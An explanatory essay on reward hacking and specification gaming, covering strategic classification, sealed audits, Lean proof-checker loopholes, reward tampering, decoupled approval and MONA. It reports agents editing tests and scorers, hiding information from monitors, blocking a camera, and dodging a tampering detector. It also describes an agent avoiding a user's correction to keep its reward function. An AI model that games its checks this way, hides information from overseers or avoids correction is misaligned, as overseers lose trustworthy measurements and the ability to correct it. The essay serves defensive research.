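*Strategic classification* is the study of what happens when people know the rule that scores them and adapt to it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, or better engineers might contribute more. Once the company rewards contributions, applicants will make more of them, but they will become better engineers only if contributing improves their skills.

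Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a scoring rule f produces as the average change in true quality, Y, when people respond to it:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

It is tempting to conclude that a rule is safe if it uses causes of quality and unsafe if it uses mere signs of it. One of their examples shows that this is too simple. Let X be how much an applicant practises, Y her skill, and Z the quality of her portfolio. Practice causes skill, and skill shows in the portfolio, but a better portfolio doesn't make anyone more skilled:

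X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = Y + U₃

The U terms are independent and random. The company scores only the portfolio. Suppose changing practice by a and the portfolio by b takes the applicant ½(a² + 2cab + (1 + c²)b²) in effort, where c sets how the two activities interact. She gains most, after subtracting effort, by choosing b = 1 and a = −c.

| How practice and portfolio work interact | c | Change in score | Change in skill |
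|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Practice makes portfolio work cheaper | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The two compete for time | 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The company sees the same one-point rise each time. If it could observe and score practice instead, practice and skill would both rise by 1 + c², whatever the sign of c. So scoring a merely correlated feature can encourage improvement, but only if the costs happen to be favourable.

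Their main theorem is that designing good incentives is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a procedure could take data and costs and either return a rule that produces improvement or report that none exists. It could then be run on two directly linked variables, such as contributions and skill, with costs that let people change only their contributions. It would return a rule if contributions cause skill and report that none exists if skill causes contributions. Running it once for each link would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, which observational data generally can't do.

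The proof assumes that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average. This fails if, for example, the effect is the cause multiplied by a random number that averages zero. The theorem doesn't rule out good incentives, and Miller and colleagues say that their results are not "hardness results per se". The company could learn whether contributing to open-source projects improves skill by asking a random half of its trainees to contribute and testing everyone a year later. But it can't learn this from past correlations alone, however much data it has. Later methods, such as the one in *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), train the scoring rule to account for changes in both what people present and their true quality.

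Many features also can't be classed simply as causes or signs of quality. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often change an observable feature by changing something unobserved that may or may not affect their true quality. An exam mark can rise because a student learned the material or because she cheated, so it makes little sense to label the mark itself a cause or a sign.

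### When cheating is possible but doesn't pay

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model the hidden effort directly. A student divides her time between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks and chooses how much each counts. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

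An hour of studying raises each of the student's two marks by 2 points, while an hour of either kind of cheating raises only one mark, by 3. She therefore cheats if only the test counts, but studies if both marks count equally, because studying then earns her 4 points an hour and cheating still earns 3.

This stops working if studying adds only 1 point to each mark. The student can then replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 20 minutes left to raise them further. No weighting can prevent this. In general, the teacher can induce studying if

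(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to any number of activities and features. The only obstacle is that the agent may be able to swap the desired effort for something else that does at least as well on every feature and takes less effort in total. If it can't, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the desired effort. More complicated rules can't succeed where every weighted sum fails, provided that better marks never lower the grade.

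This approach leaves the side routes to the marks open, so it fails the condition on routes. It meets only the weaker condition that separation never benefits the optimiser. The teacher also has to know every available activity and what it yields. If the student finds a stolen answer book that adds 3 points per hour to each mark, she gets 6 points for an hour with it and only 4 for an hour of studying, and no choice of weights will make studying the better option. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for agents who don't fully understand the rule. But Kleinberg and Raghavan reject secrecy as a robust solution, because people learn about a hidden rule by watching the decisions it produces.

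### Paying for improvement on a sealed audit

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) studies a program that learns to predict data and chooses what to learn from next. Rewarding the program for prediction errors, to make it curious, has the well-known flaw that it may end up watching television static, which it can never predict. An older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rewards *compression progress*, which is improvement in how well the program can predict or compress its experience. But a program that picks its own data can make easy progress on material that doesn't matter.

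Mittal and Gupta therefore measure progress on a *sealed audit*, a fixed distribution of test cases that the program can't choose, alter or inspect. Its loss E is its average prediction error on that distribution. After each training step, the reward is the fall in the loss:

rₜ = Eₜ₋₁ − Eₜ

If the losses are 5, 3, 4 and 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, which is the fall from 5 to 2. The total always equals the overall fall in loss, because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once. The program therefore can't get more total reward than its improvement on the audit.

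Without the negative reward, the same losses would give a total reward of 4 for an improvement of 3. A program could then forget something and relearn it forever, alternating between losses of 3 and 4, and receive a reward of 1 per cycle. Rewards cancel exactly only if they all count equally. If later rewards count for 10 per cent less at each step, losses of 5, 3 and 5 give a total reward of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 for no net improvement.

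Random noise can't raise the measure forever either. The lowest possible average loss on a fair coin flip is 1 bit, so a program that starts at 1.5 bits can improve by at most 0.5 bits on coin flips.

In practice the designers have only a finite panel of test cases. Let Δ be the largest gap between the panel loss and the true loss for any model the program could become. The panel might overstate the starting loss by Δ and understate the final loss by Δ, so the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long training lasts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible models, fixed before anyone draws the panel, and losses range from 0 to 4.6. With a panel of 512 cases, 2Δ is at most about 0.94 with 95 per cent confidence. Using four times as many cases halves this bound.

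A large neural network can become any one of far more than 1,000 models, and if it can memorise the panel, the bound is useless. Mittal and Gupta tested this case and two others that break their assumptions.

| Change to the scheme | Apparent progress | True progress on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Count only gains | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Score the program on data it selects | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
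| Let it train on a panel of 24 cases | 2.39 | −1.50 |

The program can overfit even a panel it never sees, so the scores have to be kept secret as well as the questions. In another experiment, an attacker submitted 8,000 models to a panel of 200 cases and learned only their scores. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, well above the limit of 1.64, in all 20 runs. That limit matches the formula for 8,000 models fixed in advance, but the attacker chose each model after seeing earlier scores, which allows a much larger gap. Rounding the scores eliminated the gap, as did releasing only one score or using a "ladder", which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. With the scores released in full, the attacker still won every run against panels of up to 800 cases but none against panels of 3,200 or more.

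Using the audit reward to choose what to learn worked only slightly better than choosing at random. The program could train on 24 families of grid puzzles and 8 of pure noise. Its accuracy was 0.387 with audit rewards, 0.376 with random choice, 0.338 when prediction error guided it, and 0.391 when it knew which families were noise. With audit rewards it spent 22 per cent of its training on noise, compared with 25 per cent for random choice and 50 per cent for prediction error. The reward's main benefit is that it can't overstate progress, which Mittal and Gupta call "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee".

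### Proofs that a machine checks

Mittal and Gupta also checked the core of their argument in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program, the *kernel*, checks every step. If the kernel is correct, it accepts a file only if the file contains a valid proof of the theorem it states, no matter how clever the agent is or how it found the proof. For an agent whose goal is to prove a particular formal statement, this guarantee comes very close to meeting the condition on routes. AI developers now use such proofs to support their claims. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI released Lean versions of ten new results.

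An agent could still get past the kernel by submitting a proof of a different theorem or adding an *axiom*, a statement Lean accepts without proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The benchmark guards against this with a program called Comparator, which compiles the agent's file in isolation, requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, rejects any axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Five AI systems were tested with full use of a command line and $300 per problem. One solved 3 per cent of the problems and the others solved none. These scores give no sign that any system got around Comparator.

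### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a textbook theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. Automatic translators accept all three.

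If a translation error makes a statement false, the agent can't prove it and earns nothing, but if the error makes the statement trivial, the agent can prove it at once and earn full reward. An agent trained on a mixture of statements will therefore succeed most easily where the translation lost something from the original. This is decoupling through a broken validity condition.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions containing about 10,000 problems, and 398 of these came with a proof of the defect. Many versions repeat the same problems, and 199 of the proven defects were axioms or placeholders in a single collection, so the counts aren't error rates. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. For instance, Lean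 evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in whole-number arithmetic, which can change a statement's meaning unnoticed. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) also found simplified goals and added assumptions that made problems easier.

The defects lowered some scores and raised others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems whose statements were unprovable. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' success rates.

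Checking translations is hard to automate. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.2 to find errors of meaning, it caught 91 per cent of them, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithful. In 12 cases, compiling became a proxy for faithful translation when the system silently corrected a student's small mistake to make the Lean version compile. Experts also disagree. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a formal statement that one expert-curated benchmark accepted and another flagged as defective.

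Sometimes the original problem is itself misstated or ambiguous. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the first step was to confirm that the statement was correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the case as a mistranslation. But Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős himself omitted a key hypothesis when he wrote the problem down. On Tao's account, even a perfect translation of the written problem would have missed what Erdős meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a similar ambiguity in problem 741, where an AI system disproved the statement under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, while a third reading remains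 open.

### When the checker is wrong

The other weak point is the checker. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success when the kernel had checked nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. They warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole that increases reward.

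Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different fault, which the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result and the compiled program gave a non-empty one. The firm combined the two results into a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The "proof" used a shortcut that trusts the compiler, so the error wasn't in the kernel. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof showed the shortcut, and Comparator's axiom check is meant to reject proofs that use it.

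Faults in the kernel are more serious. The Lean (2026) release note of 22 July describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't affect Comparator. The release note of 28 July describes another, which affected Comparator too. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The developers fixed the bug one hour after it was reported to them, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug in it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants.

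These cases weaken the guarantee, but it still has value. The kernel is a small, public program, and anyone can recheck an old proof with a corrected version, which most proxies don't allow. It is harder to get a false proof past several independent checkers, though Kumar's example shows that two may not be enough. Rechecking helps less in training, because a false proof that earned a reward has already changed the model.

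### Choosing the statement and the audit

A theorem can also be correctly stated and proved and still leave out much of what people want. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that left every file unchanged would satisfy that theorem too. The converted library also passed zlib's ordinary test suite, and evidence for what the theorem leaves out had to come from those tests.

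A post on kirancodes.me in April 2026 reports two bugs found while testing lean-zip, a compressed-file library written in Lean with machine-checked proofs. One was in its archive reader, which no proof covered. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which all the proofs assumed was correct. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that neither bug was in the proven code.

The sealed audit has the same limitation. It works when designers can draw fresh examples of what they want and score each one correctly, as they can with predictions. It is much less useful for a lasting repair or sound career advice, where designers may not know the correct score for years. Mittal and Gupta's theorem guarantees only that the rewards add up to the improvement in the audit loss. It doesn't make that loss a better guide to the true goal.

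Instead of relying on twenty passing tests, the shop owner could ask her coding agent to prove that the checkout charges the right price for every basket and every pair of discount codes. To state that theorem, she would have to decide which discount applies first when a customer with a £100 basket enters codes for 10 per cent off and £10 off. The total is £80 if the percentage comes first and £81 if the fixed sum does. If she chooses the wrong order, the agent can prove the theorem for a checkout that charges the wrong price whenever a customer combines these codes.

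## Can the judge of success be kept out of the agent's reach?

Even if the shop owner states the right theorem, or collects tests that cover every customer, something still has to compute a score and deliver it to the agent. An agent that can interfere with this process has another way to raise its score. It might edit the scorer, as the coding agent does when it rewrites the expected totals, or influence the people who rate its work or the data that will train the next reward model. Feedback that an agent can distort in these ways comes through a *corrupted reward channel*.

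In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) doubt that the obvious defence, isolating or encrypting the scorer, will keep working indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs in which an agent that could reach the scorer would gain nothing by changing it.

### The delusion box

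In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that an agent can program and that all of its observations pass through. They considered four idealised learning agents with unlimited computing power and concluded that three would use the box to deceive themselves.

A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't even need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box once

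p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, being two-thirds sure is enough.

An agent whose goal is to make certain observations will fake them if that is quicker than doing the real task. An agent that gets utility from correct predictions will feed itself observations that are easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to do either, because it learns nothing from observations it programmed itself. But this doesn't help a shop owner who wants her checkout repaired, because seeking knowledge is a different goal from repairing it.

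In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) considered agents that judge a plan by applying a utility function to the whole history of actions and observations they expect from it, instead of relying on a reward signal. Such an agent gains nothing by overwriting a reward signal, but it could still fake the observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed way of doing the task reliably works, a function of the full history can prevent such faking by giving credit only to an agent that has followed that method exactly. But designers who knew the method in that much detail could program the agent to follow it.

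In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Suppose an agent is meant to collect diamonds and tapes a picture of one over its camera lens. It knows it put the picture there, so its estimate of how many diamonds it has collected doesn't rise. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that this approach requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, as a person would by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

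The reward function must also decode the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent stores 90 per cent confidence in one state and 10 per cent in another as (0.9, 0.1). If further training leads it to store that belief as (0.1, 0.9) instead, an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite behaviour.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Whether an agent gains from tampering depends on what affects what, which Everitt and colleagues map with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the quantities it maximises, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

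For the coding agent, put its edits in a square, the checkout code and the test file in two circles, and the score in a diamond. The edits can affect both the code and the test file, and both of these affect the score. This gives two paths:

edits → code → score

edits → test file → score

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a diamond. The test file lies on such a path, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with it. If the owner computes the score with a copy of the tests that the agent can't change, she removes the arrow from the agent's test file to the score, which also removes the incentive to edit that file.

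*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an informal test for such an incentive. Suppose the agent could choose its effect on one thing separately from its effects on everything else. If that choice would matter to how well the agent does, it has an incentive to control that thing.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. For example, the score might not depend on the test file at all, even though the diagram has an arrow between them.

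### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that plans ahead can judge every future outcome by the reward function it has now. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. If Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, Θₜ is the reward function in force then, and k is the present, the objective changes from

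Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose the coding agent has a 60 per cent chance of repairing the checkout honestly, and is certain to pass the tests if it edits their expected totals. Scoring each plan with the tests that would exist after it is carried out gives tampering an expected score of 1 and honest work 0.6. Scoring with the present tests gives tampering 0, because the checkout would still be broken.

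Having an agent judge plans by its present reward function removes the direct gain from changing that function, but may give the agent a reason to protect it. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent makes both objects valuable and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it accepted the correction, it would later remove the rocks to make room for diamonds, which would be a loss under its present reward function.

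The agent can avoid this by planning as if its present reward function would also guide all its later choices. A correction changes nothing in this plan, so the agent has no reason to prevent or seek one. In the grid world, it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental damage, so designers have to decide whether protecting the reward function or being able to correct it matters more.

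The result also depends on assumptions about the reward function:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It scores the state of the world, not the contents of future reward functions.
- For an agent that foresees changes to its reward function, these changes must reveal nothing else useful. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to learn from the user's reaction.

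Alternatively, the agent can treat what users tell it as evidence about a fixed reward function that it can't influence. It then has no reason to make users say misleading things, but it still benefits from learning more from them. This incentive to learn is usually helpful, though Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate a user about her preferences.

All these designs suit an agent that predicts a plan's consequences before acting. In much of reinforcement learning, the agent acts first and training reinforces whatever scored well, so the training procedure has to deal with corrupted feedback.

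### Rating one action while doing another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train agents on *approval*, a supervisor's rating of an action that accounts for the action's long-term consequences. Normally the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so an action that tampers with the ratings also corrupts the rating it receives.

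With *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training then uses that rating to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so the agent learns to press the button. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled, meaning that the action the supervisor rates is chosen independently of the action the agent takes. If the agent currently presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 on average to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so training favours working.

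In general, let δ(k) be the honest rating of the queried action k, and c(a) the corruption caused by the executed action a. The agent observes

δ(k) + c(a)

Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average corruption is the same for every k and doesn't affect how the values of k compare. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training step is then the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings, so the supervisor doesn't have to recognise or penalise tampering.

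The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Some assumption is necessary, because no agent could learn if tampering replaced every rating with the same number. But this one is strong, and Uesato and colleagues doubt it often holds in practice. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. If the agent presses it with probability p, the average rating is 10p for pressing and 1 for working, so training reinforces pressing once p exceeds 0.1. An agent that starts by pressing it rarely is still safe. The supervisor also has to rate actions accurately without seeing their results, since the agent may never carry them out.

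Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The simulation stores each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They count an episode as tampering if the stored value is ever wrong by more than 10. These are the results for one task:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
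| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Both approval results are for policy-gradient training, which adjusts action probabilities directly. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

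Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. Agents trained to maximise approval of each individual action tampered when they happened to pass the blocks, but didn't seek them out. The approval was also unusually good, because it came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. So the results show that decoupling helps when the supervisor is reliable, but not how well it would work with human ratings.

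In the last row of the table, the agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. The rate was the same with decoupled approval. Removing the incentive to tamper doesn't give an agent a reason to avoid tampering by accident.

### Gains that don't count

The process that produces the score may include people whose opinions the agent can change. A recommender rewarded for each click can get more clicks by finding videos its users like or by making their tastes more predictable. Designers could try to penalise undesirable changes, but they would first have to say which changes are undesirable.

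*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids this by scoring an action on only some of its effects. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as political beliefs may be. The designers choose a default action, estimate how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken it, and score every action as if the delicate part had developed that way. In the diagram, this removes the path from the action through the user's opinions to the score but keeps the other paths.

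In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and gets 10. If the agent instead scores its plans as though the person will stay where he is, pushing him no longer appears to open the short way, so the agent takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the calculation starts from his new position and the agent takes the short way.

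The objective gives the agent no credit for anything it gains by moving the person, but it doesn't require the agent to leave him where he is. It doesn't penalise pushing him or reward helping him out of the river.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the idea in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their preferences somewhat. Accurate recommendations change them faster because they show each user more of the same topics.

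Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the protected thing is also *stable*, meaning that the agent is unlikely to harm it as a side effect. A reward program on a separate computer may be stable, because few ordinary actions would alter it. It is much less clear whether people's opinions are stable, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard proving stability as an open problem.

To score a month of recommendations, the designers also have to know what a user would have clicked on if she had seen those recommendations but developed the opinions she would have had without them. They generally can't measure this, because no real user can be in both conditions. Experiments alone can't determine the answer beyond effects within a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how opinions change.

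### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some tampering takes several steps. The agent does something early that makes a later evaluation easier to pass, and training reinforces the early step because of the later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this connection. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training adjusts each action using only that action's own reward:

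immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

Rewards for later actions don't count when the agent is trained on its current action. The agent can still act on long-term plans, but training favours a step towards a distant goal only if the overseer can see why the step is useful. In a causal influence diagram of this setup, no path runs from an action to later rewards. The agent has no incentive to control later states, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its present action.

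One of their experiments resembles the shop. A language model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, which earn a reward for being correct but not for being thorough. It then writes a program and gets a reward for passing those tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9, against 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA adjusts the test-writing step using only the 0.9 that either kind earns, so it favours neither, unless the overseer also rewards thoroughness.

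Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, ten times with each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them, but those programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

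In another task, the model summarises a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that her tiny margin needed careful consideration.

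The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationalities. The MONA-trained model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, but it found almost none with either training method.

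An accident in one experiment suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide nationality. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that rewards for later decisions can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes the hiding.

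The third task was a grid world with two blocks, in which an agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. By obstructing the camera with one block, the agent can score with both, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to do this, and the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon worked without leading the agent to obstruct the camera.

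### What short-sighted training gives up

An overseer can't approve a plan for merits she doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder, so training with human approval would probably not have produced it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the score is exactly right and a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When the score may be wrong, an incomprehensible plan with a high score could be a discovery or a hack. Because MONA can miss good plans in this way, they advised in early 2025 against using it on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

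Letting the overseer see how each action turns out might improve her estimates, but it can also bring the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval of a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The summarising model learned to hide clues about nationality that influenced the copy's decision. Asking better forecasters might fail similarly. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden clues and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

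MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If the shop's agent can edit the expected totals and run the tests with a single command, the edit and its reward belong to the same step. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough to evaluate each one properly, which is harder when a more capable agent can do more in one step.

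### When the diagram is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on the designers knowing what the agent can affect. Suppose the shop owner moves the tests to a separate computer and leaves the arrow from the agent's edits to the scorer out of her diagram. That computer still has to run the agent's code, and the code might change the expected totals while it runs. The diagram therefore needs the arrow, and any guarantee that assumes its absence doesn't apply to her shop.

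Designers can look for such mistakes by checking whether the scores are accurate, but using the check as a training signal can make it less reliable. In the apple-collecting experiment, Uesato and colleagues tried their tampering detector on an agent that hadn't trained against it, and the detector caught every episode with tampering. They then trained an agent that was penalised whenever the detector fired. That agent learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without being caught.

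They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent, which gives the agent no feedback to learn from. Designers who kept retraining until an agent passed would still be selecting for agents that the detector misses. In the shop, the owner could copy the scorer's files before each run, compare the copy with the files afterwards, and investigate any change instead of just subtracting points for it.

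## Can the manner of pursuit be written into the objective?

Even a scorer that no agent can tamper with measures only what its designers built it to measure. The shop's coding agent passed untampered tests with a repair it had copied by breaking into another company's private code. To rule out the break-in, the owner has to account for the agent's conduct, either by adding a rule alongside the goal or by changing what counts as reaching it.

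### A rule beside the goal, or part of it

"Win, and do not cheat" treats the ban on cheating as a *side constraint*, a rule separate from the goal. Under this instruction, a chess player who moves a piece while her opponent looks away and then gives checkmate has won but broken a rule. Arguably, though, she hasn't won, because winning at chess means reaching checkmate by legal moves. On that view, the ban on illegal moves is a *constitutive condition*, part of what reaching the goal means.

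The two ideas lead to different objectives. Let G be the result of a run, and let C be 1 if the agent's conduct was acceptable and 0 if it wasn't. A *constrained decision process*, the usual way to add a side constraint in reinforcement learning, leaves G alone and limits how often the agent may break the rule:

maximise E[G], subject to P(C = 0) ≤ δ

The simplest constitutive version gives the agent nothing for a run that breaks the rule:

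maximise E[G × C]

Suppose a careful plan earns 80 and never breaks the rule, while a bold plan earns 100 but breaks the rule one time in ten. If the condition is constitutive, a run that breaks the rule scores zero, so the careful plan averages 80, the bold plan averages 90, and the agent chooses the bold one. Under a side constraint with δ = 0, it has to choose the careful plan. If δ is 5 per cent, it can choose each plan half the time and average 90, because runs that break the rule still count for 100. So a constitutive condition isn't automatically stricter than a side constraint, since an agent may accept a small risk of scoring zero.

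Forfeiting the prize also does little to deter an agent that couldn't have won it honestly, because honest failure earns 0 too and any violation the owner misses earns more. She can fix this by scoring a detected violation at −M. When she catches a fraction d of violations and a successful repair is worth 100, cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − d) × 100 < d × M

A penalty of just over 1 point is enough when d is 0.99, but it has to exceed 100 when d is 0.5. She also has to check whether honest work can score below zero, as it can when the score is a profit. If so, an agent that expects a loss of 20 could improve its score to 0 by getting caught.

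### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers often add rules one at a time, after they see behaviour they dislike. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why Yudkowsky expects this to fail with capable systems. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it starts researching a new one. They penalise the AI for forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin.

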